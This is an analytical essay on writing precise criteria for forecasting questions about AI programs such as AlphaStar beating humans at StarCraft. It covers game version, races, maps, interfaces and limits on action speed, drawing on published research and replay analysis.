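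If the match uses the current patch, the human is in practice and the result is about the game people actually play. But a forecaster in 2026 has to predict performance under rules that Blizzard hasn't written yet. A late patch can also disrupt a laboratory's preparation. The agents in DeepMind's *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), trained for 44 days, so a big change a week before the match would leave little time to adapt. This is less of a problem if the laboratory can choose the date.

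For a deadline within a few months, freezing is reasonable. For a question that stays open for years, the current patch is better, with a fallback in case the servers close:

> Each game uses the StarCraft II build that Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, requires when the game starts. The organiser publishes the full build number. If Battle.net has closed, the players use the last build that Blizzard released.

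### Races

A test of an AI has nine pairings of races instead of six, because it matters which race the AI plays and which the human plays. An AI that can beat a human Zerg player as Protoss may be unable to beat a human Protoss player as Zerg. In December 2018 AlphaStar played only one of the nine pairings, Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind chose a single race to reduce training time and noise in its internal results.

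A Tencent project gives some idea of how much smaller the task is when it is limited to a single mirror matchup. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *TSTARBOTS*, built two programs that beat every level of StarCraft II's built-in AI, including three levels that cheat, for example by seeing the whole map. They limited the work to Zerg against Zerg on one map, Abyssal Reef. The learning program chose among 165 ready-made actions, 62 of which put up Zerg buildings, produce Zerg units or research Zerg upgrades. The team would have had to write new versions of those 62 for another race. Their table of what each building and unit requires also covered only Zerg.

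Sun and colleagues describe this as winning "in the full game", meaning whole matches rather than short exercises. AIIDE uses "full game" for matches with no banned units and with fog of war on, and DeepMind used it for AlphaStar when the system played one race on one map. All three uses are defensible, which is a good reason to define the phrase in resolution criteria or leave it out.

DeepMind's figures also suggest that covering all three races takes a lot of computing. In 2018 it trained each agent for 14 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. For the 2019 version, which had one main agent per race, it used 32 chips per agent for 44 days, or about six times as much computing per agent. The 2019 version also played under tighter limits, so only part of the increase is due to the races. AlphaStar's results were still uneven, with a final rating 440 points higher as Protoss than as Zerg.

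An average over races can hide a serious weakness. Churchill's UAlbertaBot played as Random in the 2015 AIIDE competition, so the game assigned it a race at the start of each match. It won 80.2% of its games and came fourth. But it won only two games in three against some of the weaker bots, because one of its three races never beat them. An opponent who could choose which race to face could have exploited this weakness. Playing Random also has an advantage, because the opponent doesn't know the bot's race until they scout it.

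Steamhammer has a similar gap. On BASIL, its Zerg version is rated 2929 and its random-race version 2806. Under the standard rating formula, a 123-point lead means winning about 67% of games. The gap between Zerg and the bot's weakest race is probably larger, since the random version also plays Zerg a third of the time. The strongest race has also changed, from Protoss in the version 5 series to Zerg in version 6.

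On the human side, a match against one specialist can properly test at most three of the nine pairings, and only if the AI plays all three races. Testing all nine takes at least three specialists. The options therefore come in steps:

- **One pairing.** "Both players play Protoss." This is cheap to arrange, and a win is a claim about that pairing only.
- **Three pairings.** "The AI's developers name its race 30 days before the first game. It plays one specialist in each of the three races." A laboratory can still pick its best race, but it can't avoid a bad opponent for that race.
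- **Nine pairings.** "The AI plays each of the three races against a specialist in each of the three. It must meet the winning standard in every pairing separately." The last sentence rules out an average like UAlbertaBot's.

The middle option is probably the best default because it holds the AI to the same standard as human professionals, who play one race against opponents of any race. The nine-pairing version is stricter than anything required of human champions. It makes sense for a question about whether AI has mastered the game as a whole, but that question could resolve "no" even if a program could beat every living human as Protoss.

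### Maps with the standard rules

A map determines how far apart the players start, where they can expand and how easily they can defend. In the deciding game of the 2026 ASL final, on the two-player map Match Point, Park Sang-hyun sent an early worker to scout his opponent, saw a greedy opening and immediately changed his own plan (Inven Global, *Park Sang-hyun Defeats 'Ultimate Weapon' Lee Young-ho to Secure Back-to-Back Titles*, 2026). On a four-player map, the worker might have scouted an empty starting position first and found the opponent too late.

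All of AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 came on one official ladder map, Catalyst LE, for which DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind's announcement listed "playing on simplified maps" among the shortcuts of earlier systems, and Catalyst LE was not simplified. But with a pool of seven maps, the nine race pairings make 63 combinations, and those matches covered one, leaving the other 62 untested. A program that is strong in one combination is likely to be good in others, so 1 in 63 overstates how narrow the evidence was.

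According to Vinyals and colleagues, Battle.net's matchmaking chose the map and opponent for each game on the 2019 ladder. DeepMind (2019) says that AlphaStar used the same maps as human players. This was a much wider test, but the final version played only 90 games, 30 with each race, which is fewer than two for each of 63 combinations. DeepMind returned to one map and one pairing, Kairos Junction with Protoss on both sides, for most of the experiments in which it removed parts of the system to test their contribution. Those experiments provide evidence about AlphaStar's design, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform across the game.

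Requiring "the same maps as human players" doesn't settle whether the program may practise on them beforehand. Human professionals can practise on the map pool, so letting the AI do so seems fair. But to test whether a program can handle unfamiliar terrain, the criteria have to deny it access to the maps before the match.

Unseen maps are worth the trouble when testing a program that learns, although experience with bots suggests that secrecy may matter less than one would expect. The CIG competition hid its maps for years, and in 2014 used 20 unknown ones. The organisers then found that entrants usually weren't exploiting map knowledge, and from 2016 they announced the maps. However, most of those bots followed hand-written rules, often with software that analyses any terrain. A program that learns from millions of games on one map can pick up anything that stays the same from game to game,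 whether or not its developers intend it to.

New maps can also break a program for reasons unrelated to strategy, as they did at the first CIG competition. In 2013 a bot called Ximp crashed in every game it played on the map Fortress, even though that map was in the announced pool. Churchill thinks Ximp would otherwise easily have come third. A question on unseen maps therefore needs a rule for crashes. AIIDE counts a crash as a loss for the bot that caused it, which is simple, but such a loss is evidence about software testing rather than strategy.

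There are three reasonable ways to choose maps that keep the standard rules:

- **Official maps known in advance.** "The organiser draws the map for each game at random from the current ranked pool. Both players may practise on all of them." These maps have had some testing for balance, and the human knows them well. A win shows strength on the terrain that people play.
- **Official maps released after the freeze.** "The developers submit the final program before Blizzard announces the maps. Nobody may change the program afterwards." This rules out practice on the maps while keeping their quality. It depends on Blizzard still releasing maps, and the human should have only a few days with them.
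- **New maps with standard rules.** "An independent designer makes five maps after the developers have submitted the program. Both players see each map for the first time one hour before the game on it. If a program crashes, it loses that game." This is the hardest test of adaptation. The designer has a lot of influence, because a cramped or very open map can favour one race or one style, and nobody will have checked the balance.

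A win under the second or third option would be stronger evidence of general skill than a win under the first, but a loss would be harder to interpret, particularly on new maps, where the terrain may have caused it.

### Custom scenarios with their own rules

Some custom maps leave out most of the game. The 2010 AIIDE competition had two events limited to combat between small armies, but dropped them the next year for lack of entrants. In *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2015) proposed a set of Brood War scenarios so that research groups could compare particular skills. Such scenarios are useful because a full game takes a long time and a loss may have many causes.

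DeepMind and Blizzard's research tools for StarCraft II included several "mini-games". In MoveToBeacon, the program walks a soldier to a marked spot. In CollectMineralShards, it gathers minerals scattered over the map, and in DefeatRoaches, it uses a few soldiers to kill a few Zerg monsters. By 2018, according to Sun and colleagues, programs had reached the level of professional players on some mini-games but were still far from it in whole matches. Under loose criteria, a resolver that year would have had some grounds for ruling that AI had matched professionals "in StarCraft II".

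The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a popular set of 14 combat scenarios. A separate learning agent controls each unit, and the agents must cooperate to defeat an army controlled by the built-in AI. The scenarios have no economy or construction. In one, three ranged units must alternate between retreating and shooting to beat five stronger melee units. In another, six units must block a corridor against 24 attackers.

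By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most SMAC scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this skill depended on reacting to the battle. They used two standard algorithms to train agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. Such agents can do little more than follow a memorised sequence of actions. The algorithms could still use the full state of the battle during training, but the agents never saw it.

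The blind agents did worse overall than agents with normal sight, but far better than they should on a test of tactics. One algorithm's blind agents did as well as its sighted ones on several easy scenarios and still won often on some hard ones. At least one of the two algorithms produced a good blind policy on all but four of the 14 scenarios, and the corridor was one of those four.

This happens because SMAC always starts with the same units in the same places, and little happens at random afterwards. If nothing is random, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any strategy that looks at the battle, and a learning program can find it by trial and error. Ellis and colleagues supported this explanation with a second experiment, in which they took one algorithm's learned estimates of how much reward the team could still expect and tried to reproduce them from the time step alone. For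 most of a battle, the reproduced estimates were off by only 5–10% of the average value.

Their replacement, SMACv2, randomises the unit types and starting positions for each battle. In an optional mode, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so the agents have to help one another. Blind agents no longer learn to win, and leading algorithms struggle with many of the scenarios. An author considering a custom scenario can randomise it in the same way. The built-in AI is also much more predictable than a person, and a memorised script would probably fail quickly against a human who was free to try something new.

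A custom scenario can produce a clear question about a narrow skill. The title has to make the narrowness obvious, since many readers will see nothing else:

> Title: "Will an AI win 90% of battles in [scenario name], a StarCraft II combat exercise?" Both sides use version [number] of the scenario file, which has no economy or construction. After the developers submit the program, the organiser draws the units and starting positions for each battle at random. The result does not count as a win at StarCraft II.

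## What the AI sees and how it gives commands

Two programs can play the same patch on the same map but face very different tasks because their interfaces differ. One may receive a list of every visible unit with its exact position and health, while the other has to find those units in an image. One may be able to send fifty units to fifty places without moving its view, while the other has to scroll to them and click. If a question doesn't specify the interface, the resolver has to decide whether both programs' wins count.

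### Unit lists: BWAPI and the raw interface

Brood War bots can connect to the game through BWAPI. According to its documentation, a program can request information about an individual unit and give that unit its own order. A human who wants to save one wounded soldier has to move the screen to the battle, find the soldier in the crowd, click on it and then click where it should go. A bot can read the health of all its soldiers from a list and send each one to a different place, even if they are fighting at opposite ends of the map.

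By default, BWAPI applies the fog of war, so the program gets information only on units its own side can currently see. It also stops the person at the keyboard from controlling units during a game. Programmers can change these defaults unless a tournament's software enforces them. For example, the CompleteMapInformation setting, listed on BWAPI's *Flag* page, gives the bot information on every unit on the map. A bot that played through BWAPI therefore may not have had to scout. AIIDE requires entrants to use the version of BWAPI on its own site and publishes all replays and source code afterwards so that outsiders can check, but a one-off match may have neither safeguard.

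StarCraft II offers programs three kinds of input: raw, feature and render (*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, 2021). The *raw interface*, which is the closest to BWAPI, supplies a list of units with all the information about them that is visible to the player. In the version that *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes, 43 numbers describe each unit, and eight grids of 128 by 128 cells describe the map.

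A single raw action combines up to three steps that a human does separately: selecting units, choosing a command and choosing a target. The same limit on actions per minute therefore lets a player do more through the raw interface than with a mouse.

A program using the raw interface gets all its information at once, while a human has to bring that information onto the screen one area at a time. *AlphaStar Unplugged* says the raw and human interfaces do not contain significantly different information, which may be true of what a player could find out in principle.

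### Feature layers and pixels

*Feature layers* are a middle option. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced them as grids that each show one property, such as unit type, health or owner. One set covers the whole map coarsely, like the overview map in the corner of a human's screen. The other shows the area under the camera in detail. Unit types and health appear only in the detailed set, so a program has to move the camera to learn them. It doesn't have to recognise units, however, because the grids already identify each unit and its owner.

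Human players see the battlefield at an angle, while the layers show it from directly above, so the layers include a little more at the front of the screen and a little less at the back. The researchers tried playing from the layers and found that, with grids of at least 64 by 64 cells, a person could still pick out and control single Zerglings, which are among the smallest units.

Commands through this interface are close to human ones but take fewer steps. To move a selected unit, a human presses M, optionally holds shift to queue the order, and clicks on a destination. The program sends this as one command. The program still has to select the unit first, for instance by drawing a rectangle around it, so it can't give fifty units fifty different orders in one step.

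*Rendered pixels* are the image the game draws on screen. Blizzard's interface did not provide them in 2017, though Vinyals and colleagues planned to add them, and the 2021 list includes them. A program that plays from pixels has to work out from colours and shapes what each unit is, whose it is and how damaged it is. The same program could send its orders as ready-made commands, so a question that requires only that it "plays from pixels" leaves the way it gives commands unspecified.

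### Text for language models

Language models need another kind of input, and the two main text-based benchmarks show how much control the software around a model can take over. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, by Ma, Mi and colleagues, introduced TextStarCraft II, which turns the game into a written summary of resources, the player's own units and buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and research. A human would have to look in several places to collect this information and count the enemy's army, while the summary gives a number such as 16.

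The model outputs broad instructions such as "Train 5 Probes" or "Attack enemy base". Prewritten Python scripts then determine the exact positions and targets. One instruction can therefore replace dozens of clicks, including those for the unit control that decides many human games.

Ma and colleagues tested a small model, fast enough for real-time play, against four people in ten games each. The model played Protoss and the humans played Zerg. It lost every game to a professional and to a player in Grandmaster, the top league on the human ladder. It won five of ten against a player in Gold, a middling league, and all ten against a beginner. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model performed on par with Gold-level players. Results against one Gold player are weak evidence for this, since five wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate of about 20% to 80%. The results also depended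 on scripts as well as the model, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and the lack of visual input as limitations.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scripts oversimplify the game. In its benchmark, SC2Arena, the model has to name the action, the units to carry it out and the target, so it decides for itself which soldier attacks which building. It can play all three races.

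Workers still gather resources automatically, and the prompt includes an instruction not to send them to do so. The software also lists units in an order that shows which ones are close together. The prompt for StarEvolve, the agent Shen and colleagues built for the benchmark, contains expert advice. Some of this advice appears only when it is relevant, such as a warning to build more supply immediately. One example prompt gives the time of the enemy's first big attack, which a human would have to learn by scouting.

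This support can greatly change how often a model wins. Shen and colleagues ran a small model against the built-in AI's "VeryHard" level, with 60 games per set-up. The model won 55% of its games when it had a planning stage and checks that sent faulty commands back for correction, but only about one in 60 without either. A headline that a language model "plays StarCraft II" could describe either set-up.

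Opponents' labels, like the interfaces, are not standardized. Ma and colleagues call the "Harder" built-in AI level 5, while Shen and colleagues call it level 6, so a question should use the in-game name.

### A camera pointed at a monitor

The most restrictive option gives the program no data connection to the game. Elon Musk proposed something like this in November 2025 for League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. He wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, to play T1, the reigning world champions. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no better than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a human. T1 accepted on social media, but by April 2026 nobody had confirmed a date.

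Musk's conditions are much more specific than "human-like", but they would need more detail before someone else could apply them. An eye test measures how small a letter someone can read at a given distance. A person sees that sharply only in the centre of their view, while a camera can be equally sharp across the whole monitor. The reported conditions also don't say whether a robot has to press real keys or software may simulate the key presses.

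In StarCraft, a physical camera would add problems unrelated to the game, such as glare and focus. Giving the program a copy of the video signal avoids these problems, and the program must still interpret the picture. A small device that sends ordinary mouse and keyboard signals can replace a robot arm. With either the arm or the device, one command is a single click, key press or mouse movement.

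### AlphaStar's views of the game

AlphaStar played with at least three different views, and people have described two of them as a "camera" version.

In the December 2018 matches, AlphaStar used the raw interface. It could read the attributes of every visible unit on the map without moving a camera, which DeepMind compares to playing with a zoomed-out view. The fog of war still hid whatever its own units couldn't see. But AlphaStar could follow its own attack and a raid on its base at the same time, while its opponent had to choose which to watch.

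DeepMind thought that AlphaStar's ability to see the whole map at once had not decided the matches. It found that AlphaStar shifted its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals. This shows that AlphaStar acted in one place at a time, much as a human does. It doesn't show how often AlphaStar would have shifted to the wrong place, or too late, if it hadn't been able to see the rest of the map.

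After those matches, DeepMind built a second version that had to move a camera and could see and act only within the area on screen. DeepMind trained one new agent with each interface, and the camera agent became almost as strong as the other on the company's internal rating. In the live game in January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version.

Comparing the 5–0 win with the later loss doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because too much else had changed. The prototype had trained for only seven days, while the league that produced the December agents ran for 14. MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar and had time to think about them. The loss was also a single game, and even a program that would beat him 70% of the time could lose one. The internal ratings are weak evidence too, because they come from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may not exploit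 a narrow view as a human would.

The *Nature* paper has a cleaner comparison, in which agents that had only learned to imitate humans played the built-in "Elite" AI. They won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it. So the restriction does weaken the agents' play, although the built-in AI is a much weaker opponent than MaNa, and nobody has measured the effect against professionals.

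The version of AlphaStar that played on the human ladder later in 2019 used a third arrangement, in which DeepMind announced that it viewed the world "through a camera", like a human. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it still received a list of all the units it could observe, including enemies outside the camera's view, though some details of those enemies were hidden. It had to bring an area into view for certain actions, such as constructing a building, but for others it could pick a target elsewhere on the map, more precisely than a human can. It could also select any set of its own units, wherever they were. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, because it had learned from human games. They cite a professional player's statement for this rather than a measurement.

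Press accounts made the restriction sound tighter than it was. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, lead researcher Oriol Vinyals explained that AlphaStar never received information that a human camera view could not in principle provide, and that it couldn't act outside its own view. The claim about acting fits the January prototype better than the program in the *Nature* paper. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) criticized DeepMind for not clearly stating the input format, and described the input as raw game data limited to what a camera would show. This description is right about the format but overstates the limit, since the list included units off camera.

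None of these versions played from pixels. Vinyals said in the interview that "it sees numbers." Dario Wünsch, the professional known as TLO who had lost to AlphaStar, said the program might be able to tell that it has the advantage in a battle of 32 units against 31, but that such cases are rare and humans are good at judging armies by intuition. The size of this advantage doesn't affect how a question resolves, but the question's wording does. A question that required "a camera view" could reasonably be resolved either way for the ladder version, while one that required "only the pixels on the screen" would exclude it.

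### Can a match against a human be fair?

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers. They set their match conditions in consultation with professional players and Blizzard. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no such comparison can be completely fair, and lists seven dimensions on which a program and a person may differ. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to StarCraft.

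| Dimension | What may differ | In StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | A list of units or a screen |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | One command or three clicks |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Up to 200 years of games for one AlphaStar agent |
| Knowledge | Material that others have compiled | Expert rules in a language model's prompt |
| Compute | Processing power, energy and cost | A graphics card or a brain |
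| Psychology | Fear, fatigue and mood | Only the human can get nervous in a deciding game |
| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game | A human can guess what a ramp or a wall is for |

Canaan and colleagues argue that closing one gap between AI and human players leaves the others open, and that some gaps can't be closed. A program that plays from pixels can still judge more accurately than a person whether a target is within range. Unlike a camera, the human eye has a blind spot and sees poorly at the edges. A person has the advantage of recognising fire or a spider on sight and knowing roughly what to do about it. Requiring the program to use a robot arm at a real keyboard would make researchers spend their time on robotics. Adding random errors to imitate stress would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent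 would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's past.

In this strong form, the conclusion depends on Canaan and colleagues' aim of using a match to show whether an AI has human-level intelligence. Most StarCraft questions require less. They also observe that contests between humans usually regulate only input and output. People count a player's extra practice or greater calm as skill. By that standard, a StarCraft match could be fair enough if both sides saw the same screen and used the same controls, even if one had trained for centuries.

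The argument rules out criteria that rely on the word "fair" or on a phrase like "human-like perception". It does not rule out an unambiguous criterion such as "a program using the raw interface beat the reigning champion", because the result of a match can be clear even if the match was unfair. An author can avoid terms like "fair" by describing the interface and letting readers judge its fairness. The seven dimensions are a useful checklist for this, because the author can set a limit for each one or state that there is none.

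How strongly a win or a loss counts as evidence of a program's skill depends on the interface. If a program with full unit lists beats a champion, it may have won through better decisions or because it could see everything at once. A loss is strong evidence against the program, because it failed even with that help. Under a screen-only rule, a win is stronger evidence than a loss, because the program had to read the screen as well as play, and a loss may mean only that it misread the picture.

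Both questions are therefore worth asking. A screen-only win would also satisfy the permissive version, so a forecaster who gives 60% to the permissive version and 25% to the screen-only version sees a 35% chance that a program will win only by using a more convenient connection to the game than a human has.

### Sample clauses

All three versions of AlphaStar would meet the first clause below but not the second. Neither clause limits how fast the program may act, so speed needs a separate rule.

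A permissive question should still protect the fog of war, and should state whether scripts may help:

The program may use any interface, including BWAPI and StarCraft II's raw interface. It may receive data on every unit its own side can currently see, including units outside the area a human's screen would show, and may remember what it saw earlier. It must not receive anything hidden by the fog of war, so BWAPI's CompleteMapInformation flag must be off. One command may direct any number of units, and fixed scripts may carry out the program's instructions.

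For a screen-only question, the simplest safeguard is to put the program on a separate computer. A judge can then check what passes between the two machines without having to read the program's code:

The program runs on a separate computer from the game. During a game, its only input is a copy of the picture and sound that the game computer sends to a standard monitor and speakers, at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 60 frames per second. Its only output is the signals of one mouse and one keyboard, or of a device that imitates them. It uses the same camera and zoom settings as human players. It may not read the game's memory, files or network traffic. The organiser supplies the game computer and records all signals between the two machines.

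## Limiting the speed and precision of input

Early in 2019, Rick Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group how long it would be until a StarCraft II program that saw only the screen and had "human-level apm and reaction speed" was clearly better than the best humans. The median of the 20 useful replies was two years. Korzekwa later wrote that he had not worded his forecasting questions carefully enough to infer very much from the answers. "Human-level APM" is imprecise because professionals' rates run from about 200 to over 600, depending on the player, the moment and the software used to count actions. Whether many programs pass could therefore depend on which of these figures a judge treats as human.

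### How to measure speed and precision

A replay file lists every command, so anyone can calculate a player's APM afterwards, but they have to choose which minutes to include. Sc2gears, a replay analyser, normally leaves out the first 90 seconds, according to *APM Types* in its manual. Two Brood War tools leave out the first 150 seconds, according to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*. If a player taps keys at 600 APM for the first 90 seconds of a ten-minute game and plays the rest at 200, the average is 260 APM with the opening and 200 without it.

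The length of the minute used to calculate APM has varied too. StarCraft II's "game time" ran about 1.38 times as fast as real time at the "Faster" speed setting, so a player who made 300 actions per real minute had about 217 per game minute. Before version 2.0, replays showed only the game-time figure. According to Sc2gears, Blizzard also swapped the labels in versions 1.4.3 to 1.5, so "APM" showed the effective rate and "EPM" the total. A rule based on "the APM shown in the replay" would therefore have meant different things in different versions.

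Calculating EPM requires deciding which commands are redundant. Sc2gears discards commands that fail because the player is holding down a key, orders cancelled within about 0.83 seconds, and many kinds of order repeated within about 0.42 seconds. Liquipedia calls redundancy a strong assumption because it presupposes one effective way to play. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* complains that Blizzard's EPM removes only "the most obvious spam clicks".

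The rules for EPM are also based on human habits. When a person gives two attack orders within 0.42 seconds, the first is probably a slip or a nervous repeat. But a program might be sending two units to attack different enemies, and a tool that doesn't check which unit received each order could count useful commands as wasted.

Three other measures matter in a fight:

- **Burst rate** is APM over a short window, often five seconds. Twenty actions in five seconds are a burst rate of 240 APM.
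- **Reaction delay** is the time between an event and the player's response to it. A judge can rerun a replay to see when an enemy came into view and when the player responded. This gives only a rough figure, since the player may have expected the attack or been looking elsewhere.
- **Pointing error** is the distance between the spot a player meant to click and the spot they hit. A replay records where the order landed but not where the player was aiming. Measuring the error takes a separate test, in which the player clicks on marked targets. The test has to record speed as well, because people can point more accurately if they slow down.

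### Repeated clicks and held keys

In MaNa's second game against AlphaStar, his highest five-second burst was 615 APM and AlphaStar's was 495. Korzekwa examined the commands behind both peaks and found that MaNa reached his early in the game by using hotkeys to switch between his workers and his main building, without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game, and most of its commands were combat orders that needed precise timing.

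Korzekwa also tested this on himself by playing the built-in AI twice. He played the first game normally, at 50 APM, and in the second he added as many pointless clicks and key presses as he could outside combat, which raised his APM to 130. He thought the two games went about equally well. If all the extra commands were useless, about 62% of his input in the second game was redundant.

Holding down a key can produce even higher APM. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, one of the best players at the time, gave about 100 commands, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. On a computer with modified settings, a held key can repeat over 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM.

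DeepMind's chart of the December 2018 matches gives TLO an average of 678 APM and MaNa 390. In a note on TLO's figure, DeepMind mentions his rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings that move units between control groups. Criteria that took 678 APM as the human level would allow a program about 56 actions every five seconds, more than AlphaStar's own limit at the time.

### AlphaStar's limits in 2018 and 2019

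In those matches AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, according to DeepMind's chart, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. Its researchers later described four caps based on human statistics: 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60. The software dropped any action that exceeded a cap.

The version on the human ladder in 2019 had a tighter limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window, according to Vinyals and colleagues. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that it was also limited over longer windows to keep the average reasonable, but the paper's methods section gives only the five-second figure.

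The ladder version of AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation, because of network latency and computing time. It also set in advance how long it would wait before its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds and sometimes several seconds. It could therefore respond in about 110 milliseconds to an enemy that appeared just before an observation, but if the enemy appeared just after one, the response would take about 480 milliseconds with an average wait. A rule needs to set a minimum delay, because an average delay doesn't guarantee that a program never reacts faster than a person.

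The 350-millisecond reaction time in DeepMind's announcement is an average. According to the researchers, it includes an average wait of about 250 milliseconds between observations, so AlphaStar could sometimes respond in about 100 milliseconds.

Neither version of AlphaStar had to aim a mouse, so it couldn't click the wrong unit by accident. The ladder version chose points on the ground from a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues say this made it less accurate than a human within the camera's view, though not outside it. TLO, who advised the team and is an author of the paper, wrote that AlphaStar's control was "excellent and precise" but didn't feel superhuman. He knows the game far better than most judges would, but this is one participant's impression, and nobody has published a measurement of human pointing error to compare it with.

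### What a cap allows in a fight

A cap of *C* APM over a window of *w* seconds allows *C* × *w* / 60 actions in that window. For AlphaStar's caps in December 2018, this gives:

| Window | Cap | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

Under the earlier limit of 100 actions per 15 seconds, AlphaStar could have acted at 600 APM for ten seconds before having to stop for five. Many StarCraft fights are over within those ten seconds. The later limit of 22 actions per five seconds equals 264 APM, less than half the earlier burst rate.

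The caps on short windows matter much more than the one-minute cap. If a rule had only the last line of the table, 300 actions in any minute, a program could play at 120 APM for 55 seconds, which takes 110 actions, and use the other 190 in a five-second fight. It would average exactly 300 APM over the minute but reach 2,280 APM during the fight. With a cap only on the average over a whole game, it could keep even more actions for a fight.

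A five-second window has a smaller version of the same gap, since a program could use all 22 actions in one second and do nothing for the next four. If a judge divides the game into fixed five-second blocks, a program could also make 22 actions at the end of one block and 22 at the start of the next, for a total of 44 in about a second. The rule should therefore apply to any five consecutive seconds of the game.

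The total also depends on what counts as one action. StarCraft II's own APM counts an order with a target, such as an attack, as two actions. An order without a target, a right-click or a selection counts as one, and a camera movement counts as zero. Suppose a player gives 22 attack orders in five seconds, each to a different unit:

| What counts | Actions in 5 seconds | APM |
|---|---|---|
| Each order once | 22 | 264 |
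| Each order twice, as in StarCraft II's APM | 44 | 528 |
| The same, plus selecting a unit before each order | 66 | 792 |

A program that obeys a limit of 264 APM on the first count could therefore break a limit of 500 on the second. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that converting AlphaStar's actions into the game's APM is "non-trivial". They publish these figures for AlphaStar's final version and for humans on the ladder:

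| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

All three of AlphaStar's maximums are far above 264. Double counting explains part of the difference. AlphaStar could also mark an action to be issued several times, and the cap covered only non-duplicate actions, so repeats may explain much of the rest. The human maximum of 4,199 APM is 70 commands a second, which almost certainly came from holding down a key. The paper reports that AlphaStar's peaks were lower than the humans', but held keys probably inflated the human peaks.

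### Korzekwa's comparison with professionals

Korzekwa tried to find out how fast humans are when speed matters most. He asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 replays of their tournament games. He discarded those that the current version of the game couldn't open and others that repeated the same players, races or maps, and stopped when he seemed to have enough. This left 15 games between humans, and he added MaNa's five losses to AlphaStar.

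For each player, he used a replay analyser to find the three highest five-second peaks. He then watched those moments in the game and noted whether the player was mainly fighting. He also recorded two to four other five-second periods of combat per player, because the highest peaks often came at quiet times.

The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but typically peaked at 200 to 350 during it, with a few much higher values. The highest combat figures tended to include repeated clicks and orders to build more soldiers, which a player can give without aiming. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM with combat commands alone. The lowest combat peak he found for a winning player was 215, though he may have missed a higher one in the same game.

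In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its peak APM over five seconds was just under 500 or higher. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and six in which it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds. He saw no wasted clicks or switching between control groups, and its accuracy was perfect. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

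The comparison supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar "needed" nearly 500 APM to win, but the replays show only that it reached this rate. It might have won some of the games at 300 APM. AlphaStar's researchers said that it had learned from human games to repeat move orders unnecessarily, so some of its commands may have been less useful than they looked. Still, DeepMind noted that AlphaStar's effective APM during bursts was sometimes higher than that of both professionals.

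Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The forum users may have pointed him to the wrong players. He is not an expert at the game, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. The analyser seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because the windows are only five seconds long, a length he chose somewhat arbitrarily. He had expected the comparison to be very easy because a replay is just a list of commands, but separating careful combat orders from production and spam was surprisingly difficult.

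DeepMind reached a different conclusion in January 2019, suggesting that AlphaStar had won because of better decisions rather than a higher click rate or faster reactions. Its evidence was AlphaStar's lower average APM, its 350-millisecond delay and the strong internal results of the version with a camera. But average APM doesn't show short bursts of fast actions, and the camera results have little to do with speed. Korzekwa's evidence on this point is better, despite its weaknesses, because he looked at the fights.

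His figures for the ladder version are less certain. In replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar, he found peaks of no more than 380 APM, and these occurred outside combat. Vinyals and colleagues later published much higher maximums. The gap could be partly because he looked at only some of the games, and less carefully than the earlier ones, and partly because the actions were counted differently.

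### Should a machine's quickness count?

A former semi-professional player, who had ranked in Grandmaster, argued in a comment on Korzekwa's post that the APM debate is misguided. Professionals can press keys faster than they do in a fight, as MaNa's tapping shows, but they slow down because they have to work out what to do. Similarly, someone who loses at speed chess to a strong program doesn't attribute the loss to slow hands. On this view, a program with human motor control would still make mostly the same "inhuman" moves, because its real advantage is quick thinking, the same skill that separates professionals from amateurs.

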